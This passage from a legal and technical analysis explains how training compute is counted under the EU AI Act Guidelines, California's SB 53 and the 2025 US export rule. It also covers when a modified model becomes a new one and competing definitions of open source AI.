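D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. Model G's developer had 61 billion tokens of text and trained on them 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion tokens and the total compute is about 1.5 × 10^23. Someone who read "training tokens" as the size of the data set would get 9.5 × 10^20.

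The shortcut fails for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Suppose a model has 10^12 parameters, of which 5 × 10^10 are active for any one token, and is trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens. Counting only active parameters gives 6 × 10^24 operations, below every threshold for the most capable models. Counting all parameters gives 1.2 × 10^26, above California's threshold. The consultation draft defined P as the parameters active in each pass, as engineers do. The final annex defines P as the total number of parameters but restricts the formula to "some dense" models. The developer of a mixture-of-experts model must therefore use the general rule, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass and gives the smaller figure.

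The 6PD shortcut (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens) can leave out a lot of arithmetic when a model trains on very long documents. A footnote limits the shortcut to models with far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Every language model passes that test, since the threshold for even a million-token input is only about 83,000 parameters. An engineer would instead compare the input length with the model's width, the number of values it carries for each token.

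Engineers also disagree about what one operation is. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some profilers (programs that measure what a chip is doing) count this as one FLOP, while chip specifications count it as two. A logged total of 6 × 10^24 may therefore be 1.2 × 10^25 under the annex, because both of its formulas count two. The Act's definition supports the higher count, because a multiplication and an addition are two mathematical operations. But the definition, as Pinsent Masons quotes it, also includes any "assignment" involving floating-point numbers. Read literally, this covers every instruction that stores a floating-point number, which engineers don't count and neither formula includes.

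### Which work belongs in the total

The Guidelines use "training compute" in two senses. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, or to decide whether a model is one, it means the cumulative amount, which includes much more. Suppose a small developer spends 7 × 10^22 operations on updating parameters and 5 × 10^22 on generating private training data. Only the parameter updates count toward the general-purpose criterion, so the model does not meet the 10^23 threshold, even though its cumulative compute is 1.2 × 10^23. Readers can easily miss this distinction because the Guidelines refer them to paragraph 115 for the meaning of the term, but that paragraph covers enforcement dates and the definition is in paragraph 118.

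As a general rule, the cumulative count includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. In Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53, the count "shall include" compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

| Compute spent on | The Commission's cumulative count | SB 53 |
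| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data, with discarded samples | Included | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model | Included | Not mentioned |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Excluded | Not mentioned |
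| Training reward models, which score a model's answers | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Excluded | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed them all to find the ten. But it excludes compute used for failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. If a team discards a whole first batch, adjusts its instructions to the model and then keeps a tenth of the second batch, it could treat the first batch as a failed experiment and exclude its compute, or treat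 it as part of the selection and count it.

The stated reason for excluding public data is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data, which makes sense for text that a developer finds on the internet. But the wording also covers synthetic data that a developer generates and publishes itself, even though it knows exactly how much compute that data took to generate. A company close to the threshold could therefore lower its count by publishing a data set. A lawyer who read the exclusion in light of its stated reason would probably resist this, and the Commission has said that the list may change.

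The Commission counts compute differently for two small models that might perform equally well, depending on how each was made from a larger one. Suppose the large model took 10^26 operations to train. If the developer uses distillation, starting with random weights and training the small model to imitate the large one's answers, the Commission leaves out the 10^26 operations but counts the compute used to generate the answers if they stay private. If the developer instead cuts parts out of the large model and continues training what remains, the count starts at 10^26 because the Commission includes the compute that produced the existing weights.

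SB 53 leaves room to argue over whether a distilled model's training compute includes the compute used to generate its synthetic data or to train its parent model. An engineer would probably exclude both, because only updates to a model's own parameters are training. A lawyer would notice that the list after "shall include" need not be complete, and might argue that the compute used to generate the data is part of the computing power used to train the model. It is harder to argue that the parent's compute counts, because the company used it to train a different model and the legislature named fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not distillation. But someone who helped write the law could point out that distillation is the most obvious way to give a model a dangerous ability while keeping its compute under the threshold. No court or agency appears to have settled the question.

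The two laws may also differ on when counting stops. A recital to the AI Act refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment", which suggests that the count ends at release. But in its Guidelines, the Commission tells providers to keep tracking their total throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release. SB 53 counts "any subsequent fine-tuning", with no end date. A company that updates a model every month should assume that its total keeps rising.

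### One model worked through

A hypothetical company trains a dense language model with 10^11 parameters on 1.3 × 10^13 tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13, or 7.8 × 10^24 operations, and fine-tuning takes another 1.0 × 10^24. The company also uses a larger model of its own, trained with 10^26 operations, as a teacher. Running the teacher to write training material, which the company keeps private, takes 3.0 × 10^24 operations.

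| Item | Operations | Running total | Against the EU's 10^25 | Against California's 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 7.8 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | Under | Under |
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^24 | Under | Under |
| Private synthetic data | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.18 × 10^25 | Over | Under |
| The teacher's own training | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.118 × 10^26 | The Commission excludes it | Over, if it counts |

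An engineer who reports only the pre-training run, or even pre-training and fine-tuning together, will say that the model is under both thresholds, but under the Guidelines it exceeds the EU's. If the teacher has 5 × 10^11 parameters, it needs about 10^12 operations to generate each token, so 3.0 × 10^24 operations is enough to generate about three trillion tokens. If the company kept one token in ten, counting only those would add 3.0 × 10^23 operations instead and bring the total to 9.1 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. In this case, the model exceeds that threshold only because the Guidelines also count the discarded samples.

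In California, the company's small model is a frontier model only if the teacher's compute counts, which would bring the total to more than nine times the Commission's figure. If the teacher is itself a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the company is a frontier developer either way, but counting the teacher's compute would also require the company to publish separate information for the small model when releasing it.

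None of these totals is exact. The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30 per cent. The true figure for an estimate of 8.8 × 10^24 could therefore be as high as 1.14 × 10^25, above the threshold, and for an estimate of 1.18 × 10^25 it could be as low as 8.3 × 10^24. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of 10^25.

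The margin allows for honest error in an estimate. Article 51 refers to the actual amount of computation, so a provider that estimates 1.18 × 10^25 cannot subtract 30 per cent and call itself exempt. A provider that estimates 8.8 × 10^24 has no automatic duty to notify, but it would be wise to replace assumptions with measurements, such as chip logs instead of a guessed utilisation rate, and to record how it did so, which the Commission expects anyway. The consultation draft was tighter in one respect, because approximations were presumed valid if they changed the result by less than 5 per cent. An error of that size would leave 8.8 × 10^24 below the threshold.

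Under the Guidelines, providers must also estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if it meets the threshold. Under the draft, they would have estimated only pre-training compute at that stage, so the invented company would have had an estimate of 7.8 × 10^24 and nothing to report. If it has already planned the fine-tuning and the synthetic data, its estimate under the final Guidelines is 1.18 × 10^25, and it must notify the Commission before training is finished. The notification gives the total to two significant figures, here 1.2 × 10^25, and explains the method. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine.

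### How engineers measure compute in practice

Several of the Commission's rules resemble the industry's advice. *Measuring Training Compute*, a set of recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, also counts every operation equally and leaves out calculations that a developer repeats only to save memory. It ignores precision on the grounds that capability depends mainly on the number of operations, though it acknowledges that the underlying workload differs with precision.

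The Forum also departs from the Commission on other points. Its hardware method multiplies chip-days by peak speed and leaves out utilisation. For Model H that gives 1.3 × 10^24, twice the Commission's figure, which is harmless as a quick first screen but may mislead in a report. The Forum would also exclude discarded versions and branches of a model because nothing from them is explicitly in the final model. This exclusion fits the Commission's treatment of failed experiments, but the same reasoning would exclude the 90 rejected samples out of 100, which the Commission counts. If several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the Forum thinks developers should report only the best of them in any six-month period.

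Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the research group, which keeps a public database of models, estimates training compute from outside the laboratories. The group prefers to count operations from the architecture when it knows enough, and otherwise uses the hardware method with a utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI had reported roughly 2,500 days of work on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, a speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 30 per cent, and arrived at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

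Epoch AI rates its confidence in its compute estimates, and the margins of error limit how far the estimates can support a legal argument. The highest rating, "confident", means a 90 per cent probability that the true number is within a factor of three of the estimate. For "likely", the factor is ten. A "confident" estimate of 2 × 10^25 therefore covers a range from about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, which includes the EU's threshold. Epoch AI also records fine-tuning in a separate column, so its main figure for a model is not the total that counts under SB 53.

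When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Such an estimate reflects the model's capability, so it would overstate the compute used by a developer with unusually efficient methods. A regulator who relied on it to show that the developer had crossed a compute threshold would be penalising the developer for efficiency. A capable model may well deserve scrutiny, but the regulator would need a rule about capability to justify it.

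The laws rely on developers to report honestly. *FLOP around and find out*, which describes an attempt to estimate a training run's FLOP from outside, notes that a treaty between rivals could not work this way. Its own test used a machine with two older V100 chips, far smaller than a cluster of 100,000. Ansari finds that neither the EU, the US nor the UK has an independent technical means of checking a reported total. Cloud providers' billing records already show which chips a customer used and for how long. This gives N, L and a good idea of H, but not utilisation or which jobs were training. The H100 also has built-in counters, but they were meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a developer who wants to cheat. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, also treats verifying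 declared and undeclared runs as an unsolved problem and asks for standardised methods.

*Thomson* compares its total of 4.6 × 10^23 with the EU's threshold of 10^25 and concludes that the stricter duties do not apply. That total is not the model's cumulative training compute, because it leaves out the compute that produced Qwen3.5, the open-weight model the developer built on. It may be the right figure for a separate rule on companies that modify somebody else's model, which counts only the compute used for the modification. *Thomson* also counts the chips that ran a judge model to score answers during reinforcement learning, about 6 per cent of the total. The Commission excludes the compute for training a reward model but does not mention the compute for running one, so including it was the cautious choice.

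### Compute spent when people use a model

All these counts omit inference, the computation a model performs when it answers a question. The invented model with 10^11 parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token. If customers request 10^13 tokens a day, inference will use more compute in five days than pre-training and fine-tuning did.

Most of that compute has no bearing on how capable the model is, since the same model is answering many people, but the compute spent on a single question does matter. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes this model about 2 × 10^14 operations. If it instead makes 100 attempts of 50,000 tokens each and picks the best, it uses 10^18 operations, five thousand times as many, and on hard problems the result is often better. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging code all set training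 thresholds, but none attaches a duty to inference. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers straight away might need only 10^24 in one that thinks for longer.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives some evidence for the general effect by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high. o1-high had extra training in reasoning and spent longer on each answer. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems, for a small amount of additional compute. The comparison does not separate the effect of the extra training from that of the longer answering time. The extra training counts towards a legal total, although it adds little, while the compute used to answer questions does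 not count. A limit on compute spent after pre-training, such as the 10^23 in one of the treaty proposals listed in *How to Catch a GPU*, would cover the reasoning training but not the longer answering time.

Defenders of training thresholds reply that a developer knows the training total roughly in advance. The compute used for an answer depends on each user's choices after release, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn what those were. A threshold on inference would also put the same model in different classes for different customers. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the training figure, provided regulators update it and use other measures as well. Ansari similarly calls training thresholds a useful first screen that is not enough on its own. Of the twenty ways of governing inference that Ansari assesses, fifteen already have some commercial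 technology to support them, but they work mainly where a cloud company runs the model and is willing to cooperate.

The boundary between training and use is becoming hard to draw. In reinforcement learning, a model answers thousands of questions, and the developer uses its scored answers to adjust the weights. Producing an answer takes the same arithmetic as in ordinary use, but it counts as training compute if the answer feeds into an update and as inference if the answer goes only to a customer. If a company later trains on its customers' conversations, there is a fair argument for counting some of the compute that produced the model's answers as training compute, because the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The Guidelines do not discuss this case.

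A model with a low training total may still achieve leading results when it has time to think. The EU's capability test also applies below 10^25, so a provider comparing its model with the leaders should test it at the longest thinking time customers can buy. SB 53 has no such test, so the compute used to answer users cannot bring a model within its definition.

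## Deciding when a modified model counts as a new one, and who answers for it

Counting a model's training compute requires first deciding what counts as the model, and engineers rarely have only one candidate. During a training run they regularly save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at that moment, and each copy works as a model. From the last checkpoint, the team may fine-tune a chat version and a coding version, make a compressed version by quantisation (storing each weight in fewer bits), and merge two versions by averaging their weights. The product's name can stay the same while the file behind it changes every month. If asked how many models the company has, one engineer might correctly answer "one" and another "several hundred".

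A duty to document or report on a model must specify one model and one responsible party. The European Commission acknowledges in its 2025 Guidelines that distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to say what counts as a single model. Its solution depends mostly on who made the later changes.

### Later work by the same company

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the main run on a large amount of data that builds general abilities, and not with the small experimental runs before it. Anything the provider or its contractors later do to the model, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. Whether two versions count as the same model therefore depends on whether they come from the same large pre-training run, whatever their names. For example, a chat version and a coding version made from one such run are one model.

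The provider keeps one set of technical documentation up to date for the model's whole lifecycle and, if the model has systemic risk, must assess that risk continuously, not only at each release. Providers that first supplied a model in the EU before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that extension to the model's entire lifecycle. A company that released a model in June 2025 and has fine-tuned it heavily ever since can therefore still use the later date, while a competitor that released a newly pre-trained model that September could not.

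The Commission's approach is less clear when a company takes an old model and trains it on as much new data as it used the first time. The Guidelines call the large pre-training run "foundational", which suggests that there is only one and that the second run continues the model's development. But the second run, like the first, uses a large amount of data to build general abilities. The compute total is the same either way, because the Commission counts the operations used to produce any weights the developer starts from. The 2027 deadline, though, may depend on whether the second run creates a new model.

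California has no lifecycle rule. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, large frontier developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they determine when a model has changed enough to need a new report. One company could set the threshold at a certain amount of extra compute, and another at a jump in scores on dangerous tasks. Large developers must also comply with their own frameworks, so each company's criterion binds it. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, might still argue that a very lax criterion misreads the statute.

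Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report on substantially modified versions, but they do not have to write a framework, so they have neither a legal definition of "substantially modified" nor a criterion of their own. A cautious developer could adopt a larger competitor's published criterion and record its reasons.

The law also uses a similar phrase, "material modifications", in its rule for counting a model's compute, and does not define it either. A lawyer would normally assume that "material" and "substantially" mean different things because the legislature chose different words. The difference makes sense in practice, since a short fine-tuning run that improves the formatting of answers adds to the model's compute total, but hardly anyone would call the result substantially modified.

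### The EU's one-third rule

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. If a bank commissions a model from a contractor and releases it, the bank is the provider. If a laboratory uploads its model to a public repository, the provider is the laboratory, not the hosting site. If a consortium makes a model, the provider is usually the coordinator.

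A downstream modifier is anyone other than the original provider who changes a model without acting on the provider's behalf. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's interface, which of them made the change may depend on who controls the weights. The European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It borrowed the idea from EU product rules, under which a major overhaul can make an old product count as a new one.

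Nobody can measure a "significant" change directly, so the Commission added an indicative criterion. The modifier becomes a provider if it used more than one third of the original model's training compute. For a dense language model, the approximation C ≈ 6PD shows what this means. Fine-tuning all the weights leaves the number of parameters P the same, so P cancels:

(6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_new / D_original

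The modifier crosses the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission made the threshold relative because fine-tuning on the same documents takes a hundred times as many operations for a model with a hundred times as many parameters, so a fixed threshold would have treated the two modifiers differently for the same work.

A third of the original compute is a lot, and the European Commission says in a separate set of answers to common questions that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. However, compute is a poor measure of danger. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security put model weights under export control in 2025, it observed that access to the weights makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. A modifier could do that with far less than a third of the original compute. The result might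 well involve a significant change in systemic risk, which is the Commission's underlying test, but the modification would fall below the numerical threshold.

The Commission uses fixed thresholds only when the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The threshold is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 otherwise. The systemic-risk threshold comes from the Commission's draft. As Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* (2025) describes, the draft applied fixed thresholds to every modifier, with one third of 10^22 for ordinary general-purpose models.

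A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the risk would change. The Commission's answers to common questions mention only the lighter duties, so a company that relied on them alone could be unaware of the heavier ones.

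The criterion also leaves gaps. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model using 20 per cent of the model's original compute in March and another 20 per cent in September. Each run uses less than a third, but together they use more. The Guidelines do not state whether to add the two runs together, though the Commission views a provider's own work as one continuous process, which suggests that it would add them.

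A more awkward case arises when one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2.5 × 10^24. The second company used less than a third of the original compute (about 2.7 × 10^24), so it is not a provider by the numerical criterion. Yet the modified model's cumulative total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk. The original provider is not responsible for another company's changes, so perhaps no one has to notify the Commission. The Commission could reply that pushing a model over 10^25 is itself a significant change in systemic risk, which would make the modifier a provider.

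Merging two models by averaging their weights takes very few operations, about as many as the models have parameters. But the Commission's cumulative total includes the compute used to produce all the combined weights, so merging two independently trained models of 6 × 10^24 operations each gives 1.2 × 10^25. The Guidelines do not make clear whether the one-third test, when applied to the person who merges the models, also counts the compute used to produce the weights brought in.

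### The 25 per cent test in the 2025 export rule

The January 2025 export rule on chips and model weights had its own test for modified models. It controlled the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the developer had published them. It controlled a model derived from published weights only if the extra training was large enough.

BIS set that limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or "25 percent of the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. The entry contains two notes numbered 2. Technical Note 2 defines "operations" as the arithmetic performed in pre-training and any later training. The plain Note 2, directly below the quoted sentence, concerns the number of operations needed to match the most advanced published model.

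Two law firms read the reference differently. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) treats the 25 per cent as a share of the total training operations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* treats it as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. The word "defined" supports Perkins Coie's reading, because only the technical note defines operations. The position of the ordinary note supports ArentFox Schiff's.

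Suppose a company took a published model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, added 4.5 × 10^25 of its own and kept the resulting weights private. On Perkins Coie's reading, the limit was a quarter of the 1.95 × 10^26 total, or about 4.9 × 10^25, so the company would have been under it. On ArentFox Schiff's reading, the limit was a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. If that model had taken 10^26, the limit was 2.5 × 10^25 and the company would have needed an export licence. The difference never mattered because Commerce did not enforce the rule.

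If "total" means all the operations used to train the finished model, the first reading is almost the same as the EU's rule, because extra training that makes up a quarter of the total equals a third of the original training. The main difference is the floor of 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which exempted anyone who modified a smaller model.

The rule treated some other ways of deriving one model from another more strictly than the Commission does. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If that other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Checkpoints and fine-tuned variants of a model counted as a single model, so a company could not stay under a tenth by using several variants to generate the data. The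 Bureau of Industry and Security specified that models trained abroad that were already controlled stayed controlled after further training.

### One fine-tuned model under each test

A company takes an open-weight model trained with 9.8 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 4 × 10^24. The fine-tuning would occupy 1,000 H100 chips for about three months at 50 per cent utilisation, but it adds only about 4 per cent to the original compute.

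| Test | Line | Operations that count | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, original compute known | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | Under |
| EU, original compute unknown and impossible to estimate | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | Over |
| SB 53, counting both companies' compute | 10^26 | 1.02 × 10^26 | Over |
| SB 53, counting only the second company's compute | 10^26 | 4 × 10^24 | Under |
| 2025 export rule, now rescinded | At least 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | Under |

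In the EU, the company's duties depend on whether it knows how much compute was used to train the original model, which it may not. If it knows, it has no duties as a model provider. If it doesn't, a fixed threshold applies, which the company exceeds. Because the original model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the company would then have the full set of systemic-risk duties.

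The company should therefore try hard to estimate the original model's training compute before accepting that result, and a rough estimate will do. Its 4 × 10^24 operations exceed a third of the original only if the original took less than 1.2 × 10^25. The company can read the number of parameters from the files it downloaded. If this is a dense model with 4 × 10^11 parameters, its training compute would fall below that figure only if the original developer trained it on fewer than five trillion tokens. The developer's technical report, or an outside estimate, will often rule that out. The fixed line should matter mainly for models whose developers disclose almost nothing.

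In California, the model is above 10^26 if the count includes both companies' work. The statute counts "the original training run" and later fine-tuning, and does not require one company to have done both. But the definition of a frontier developer is narrower, covering a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold.

A lawyer for the company would stress the words "has used". The company used 4 × 10^24 operations and the original developer used 9.8 × 10^25, so neither has used more than 10^26. On that reading, the result is a frontier model but neither of them is a frontier developer, and since the duties fall on developers, nobody has to publish a report about it. An opposing lawyer would reply that the definition refers back to the technical specification, which expressly includes the original run. Both arguments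 fit the text, and no court appears to have chosen between them. If the original developer had done the same fine-tuning itself, it would have passed 10^26 and become a frontier developer on either reading.

### Airbnb, Qwen and the application makers

Justin Curl, a law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, reads the count as cumulative in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025). On that reading, Airbnb, a home-rental company, might technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned a model for customer service from Qwen, a family of open-weight models that it uses extensively and that the Chinese company Alibaba makes.

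This would happen only if the Qwen model was already above 10^26 or very close to it. A customer-service project would add far too little to bring a model from, say, 3 × 10^25 up to that threshold. If the original was already above it, though, even an afternoon's fine-tuning would be enough. Alibaba did not disclose the figure, so Airbnb might not be able to tell which case applies, and a Californian official enforcing the law would have the same difficulty.

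If each company instead counts only its own compute, Curl argues, application makers could build on open-weight models, escape the law, and offer abilities at or near the frontier with little oversight. His examples are Cursor, which makes a coding tool, Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, and Character.AI, which runs chatbots with invented personalities.

Curl proposes counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in AI development, which would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He admits that this is also ambiguous. A bank with 300 machine-learning engineers could probably argue either way about whether its AI business is "substantial", and the proposal does little to help an official who cannot find out how Qwen was trained. But it would deal with the strangest result, and the people applying it would be judging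 a company's business, which is easier to observe than its compute. A small application maker would not face the whole law in any case, because most of the duties apply only above $500 million in revenue.

Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute for distilled models, as the export rule sometimes did. He acknowledges that this blurs the distinction between models and that outsiders would again struggle to trace the numbers.

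Curl expects California's Department of Technology to make these changes, but the department can only recommend them. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions by regulation, but the legislature removed that power. Until the legislature acts, a company that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model has to decide for itself how to read the definitions. The cautious choice is to publish the basic transparency report, which costs little compared with a dispute over who "used" the compute.

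### Changes to the model and changes to the system

All these tests assume that the modifier changed the model. Companies often write new standing instructions, connect a search engine, filter the answers or let the model run code instead. Under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose, a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, so fine-tuning changes the model, but these other modifications change the system.

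The distinction decides which duties apply in the EU. A software firm that builds a medical assistant on another company's model is normally the provider of an AI system and has the duties for systems. A hospital that merely uses the assistant is a "deployer". Changes the firm makes to instructions, filters or tools do not count towards the one-third test, even if they let the product do things that the bare model could not.

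The firm can still become the model's provider without changing any of its weights. If the developer supplied the model outside the EU and clearly ruled out its use on the EU market, but the firm puts the assistant on sale there anyway, the Commission treats the firm as the model's provider. The firm would then have to document a training process it never saw. If the developer did not rule out EU use, the developer is the provider, so the terms of a supply contract can determine which company has these duties.

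California's statute barely separates models from systems. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers outputs from its inputs. If a company keeps a model's weights and adds the ability to run code unsupervised, an engineer would say the company has not modified the model. A lawyer could argue that, under the statutory definition, the new version is substantially modified and needs a new transparency report. The lawyer would have a weaker argument based on training compute, since connecting a tool takes no training.

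According to Sun and colleagues, much of this confusion comes from the frameworks of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), from which most regulatory definitions derive. Successive versions of those frameworks made the ambiguity worse. Definitions of "AI model" often describe a model only as part of a system, which gives readers little help in telling the two apart.

Companies can also use the boundary as a defence. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition system from as many as three billion images, and regulators argued that it violated people's privacy. Clearview replied that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from the database of numerical face descriptions, so any privacy duty applied to the database instead. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute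 the different outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is weak evidence that the argument works.

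## Deciding whether a model counts as open source

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model often starts with one that its developer calls "open source". In the EU, providers of open source models have fewer duties than other providers, so the label has legal effects as well as marketing value. The AI Act has its own test for open source, and a model can pass it without meeting the best-known definition of open source AI.

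The meaning of "open source" is fairly settled in software. A compiler turns source code into a file that runs, and an open source licence lets anyone use, change and share the source code. Models have no exact equivalent of source code. Weights run like the compiled file, but people can also change them directly by fine-tuning, as they would edit source code. Recreating the weights from scratch takes the training data, the training code and more computing power than most organisations can afford. People disagree about which of the weights, training data and training code a developer must share for a model to count as open source.

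### What each group means by the term

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has approved software licences since the late 1990s, published version 1.0 of its definition of open source AI in October 2024. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also provide three things that people need in order to modify it:

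- Information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". It must describe all the data, including any that the developer cannot share, and explain how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list the data that is public or available from third parties, even for a fee.
- The complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data.
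- The parameters, under terms that the Initiative approves.

The Open Source Initiative's definition does not require developers to publish their training data. A hospital could train a model on patient records and still meet the definition if it described the records thoroughly and released everything else. The Initiative's shorter explanations are easy to misread on this point. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* includes "all legally shareable data" in a list of components, which sounds as if the developer must publish the data itself. For public data, the definition requires only a list of the data and where to find it.

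The same requirements apply to the parts of a system. The Initiative uses the phrase "open source weights" only for weights that come with the data information and the code used to produce them, so a file of weights alone does not qualify, however permissive its licence.

People who use these models disagree about what counts as open source. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 and used software to group the posts into 56 topics. From the 23 relevant topics, they selected 55 heavily discussed posts about what openness means and why people adopt open models, and 79 about how members build things together. One researcher sorted the discussions into themes, which the whole team then debated.

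Some members, whom the study calls purists, want all the data, code and weights needed to rebuild the model. This is stricter than the Initiative's definition, which accepts a description of the data. Other purists think it is enough to open the code that runs the model. They argue that traditional open source licences never required a program's icons and other fixed assets to be open, only that users could substitute their own, and they regard weights as an asset of this kind.

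The pragmatists care about what they can do with a release. One called the source of a language model "economically useless", because hardly anyone could afford to retrain the model, and valued the weights far more. Pragmatists also pointed out that the commercial limits in restricted licences are so high that most individuals and businesses will never reach them.

The study shows which positions exist, but not how common each one is. Its sample of the most discussed posts probably favoured contested topics, and it came from a forum whose members already like open models. Still, an engineer who says "open source" in a meeting could hold any of these views.

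Companies have used "open source" loosely for years. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, praised open source for letting more developers build with new technology. But the licence required any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta (Fortune, 2023). In August 2026, Fortune (2026) described Meta's new Muse Glimmer models as open source and reported that Zuckerberg had published an essay in favour of American open-source AI. Hugging Face (2026), the main site for sharing models, responded to the release by calling Meta "the OGs of open source LLMs", which implies that the older Llama models were open source too.

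| Reading | Training data | Training code | Weights | Limits on use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Source Initiative | Detailed description | Required | Required | None |
| Practitioners who want to rebuild the model | The data itself | Required | Required | None |
| Practitioners who apply software licences strictly | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, if the code that runs the model is open | None |
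| Pragmatic practitioners | Not needed | Not needed | Usually what matters | Tolerable if few users meet them |
| AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Not needed for the label | Not needed | Required | Proportionate safety limits only |

### The AI Act's test

The Act exempts some providers that release a general-purpose model under a "free and open-source licence" from three duties, according to the European Commission's 2025 Guidelines. These providers need not write technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for companies that want to build the model into their products, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there.

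Whatever the licence, the provider must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The policy must respect the rights that authors and publishers have reserved against text and data mining. The Commission reasons that an open licence reveals little about the data or about how the provider handled copyright.

If the model has systemic risk, the exemption does not apply at all. For any other model, a provider needs a "yes" to each of these questions:

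1. *Access.* Can anyone obtain the model without paying? The provider may check users' identities for safety or security, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.
2. *Use.* Does the licence allow use for any purpose, apart from proportionate safety limits? The provider may require users to credit it, or to share the model and its derivatives on the same terms.
3. *Modification.* Can anyone alter the model, without payment or other restrictions?
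4. *Redistribution.* Can anyone pass on the model, changed or unchanged, subject only to limited conditions such as keeping a copyright notice?
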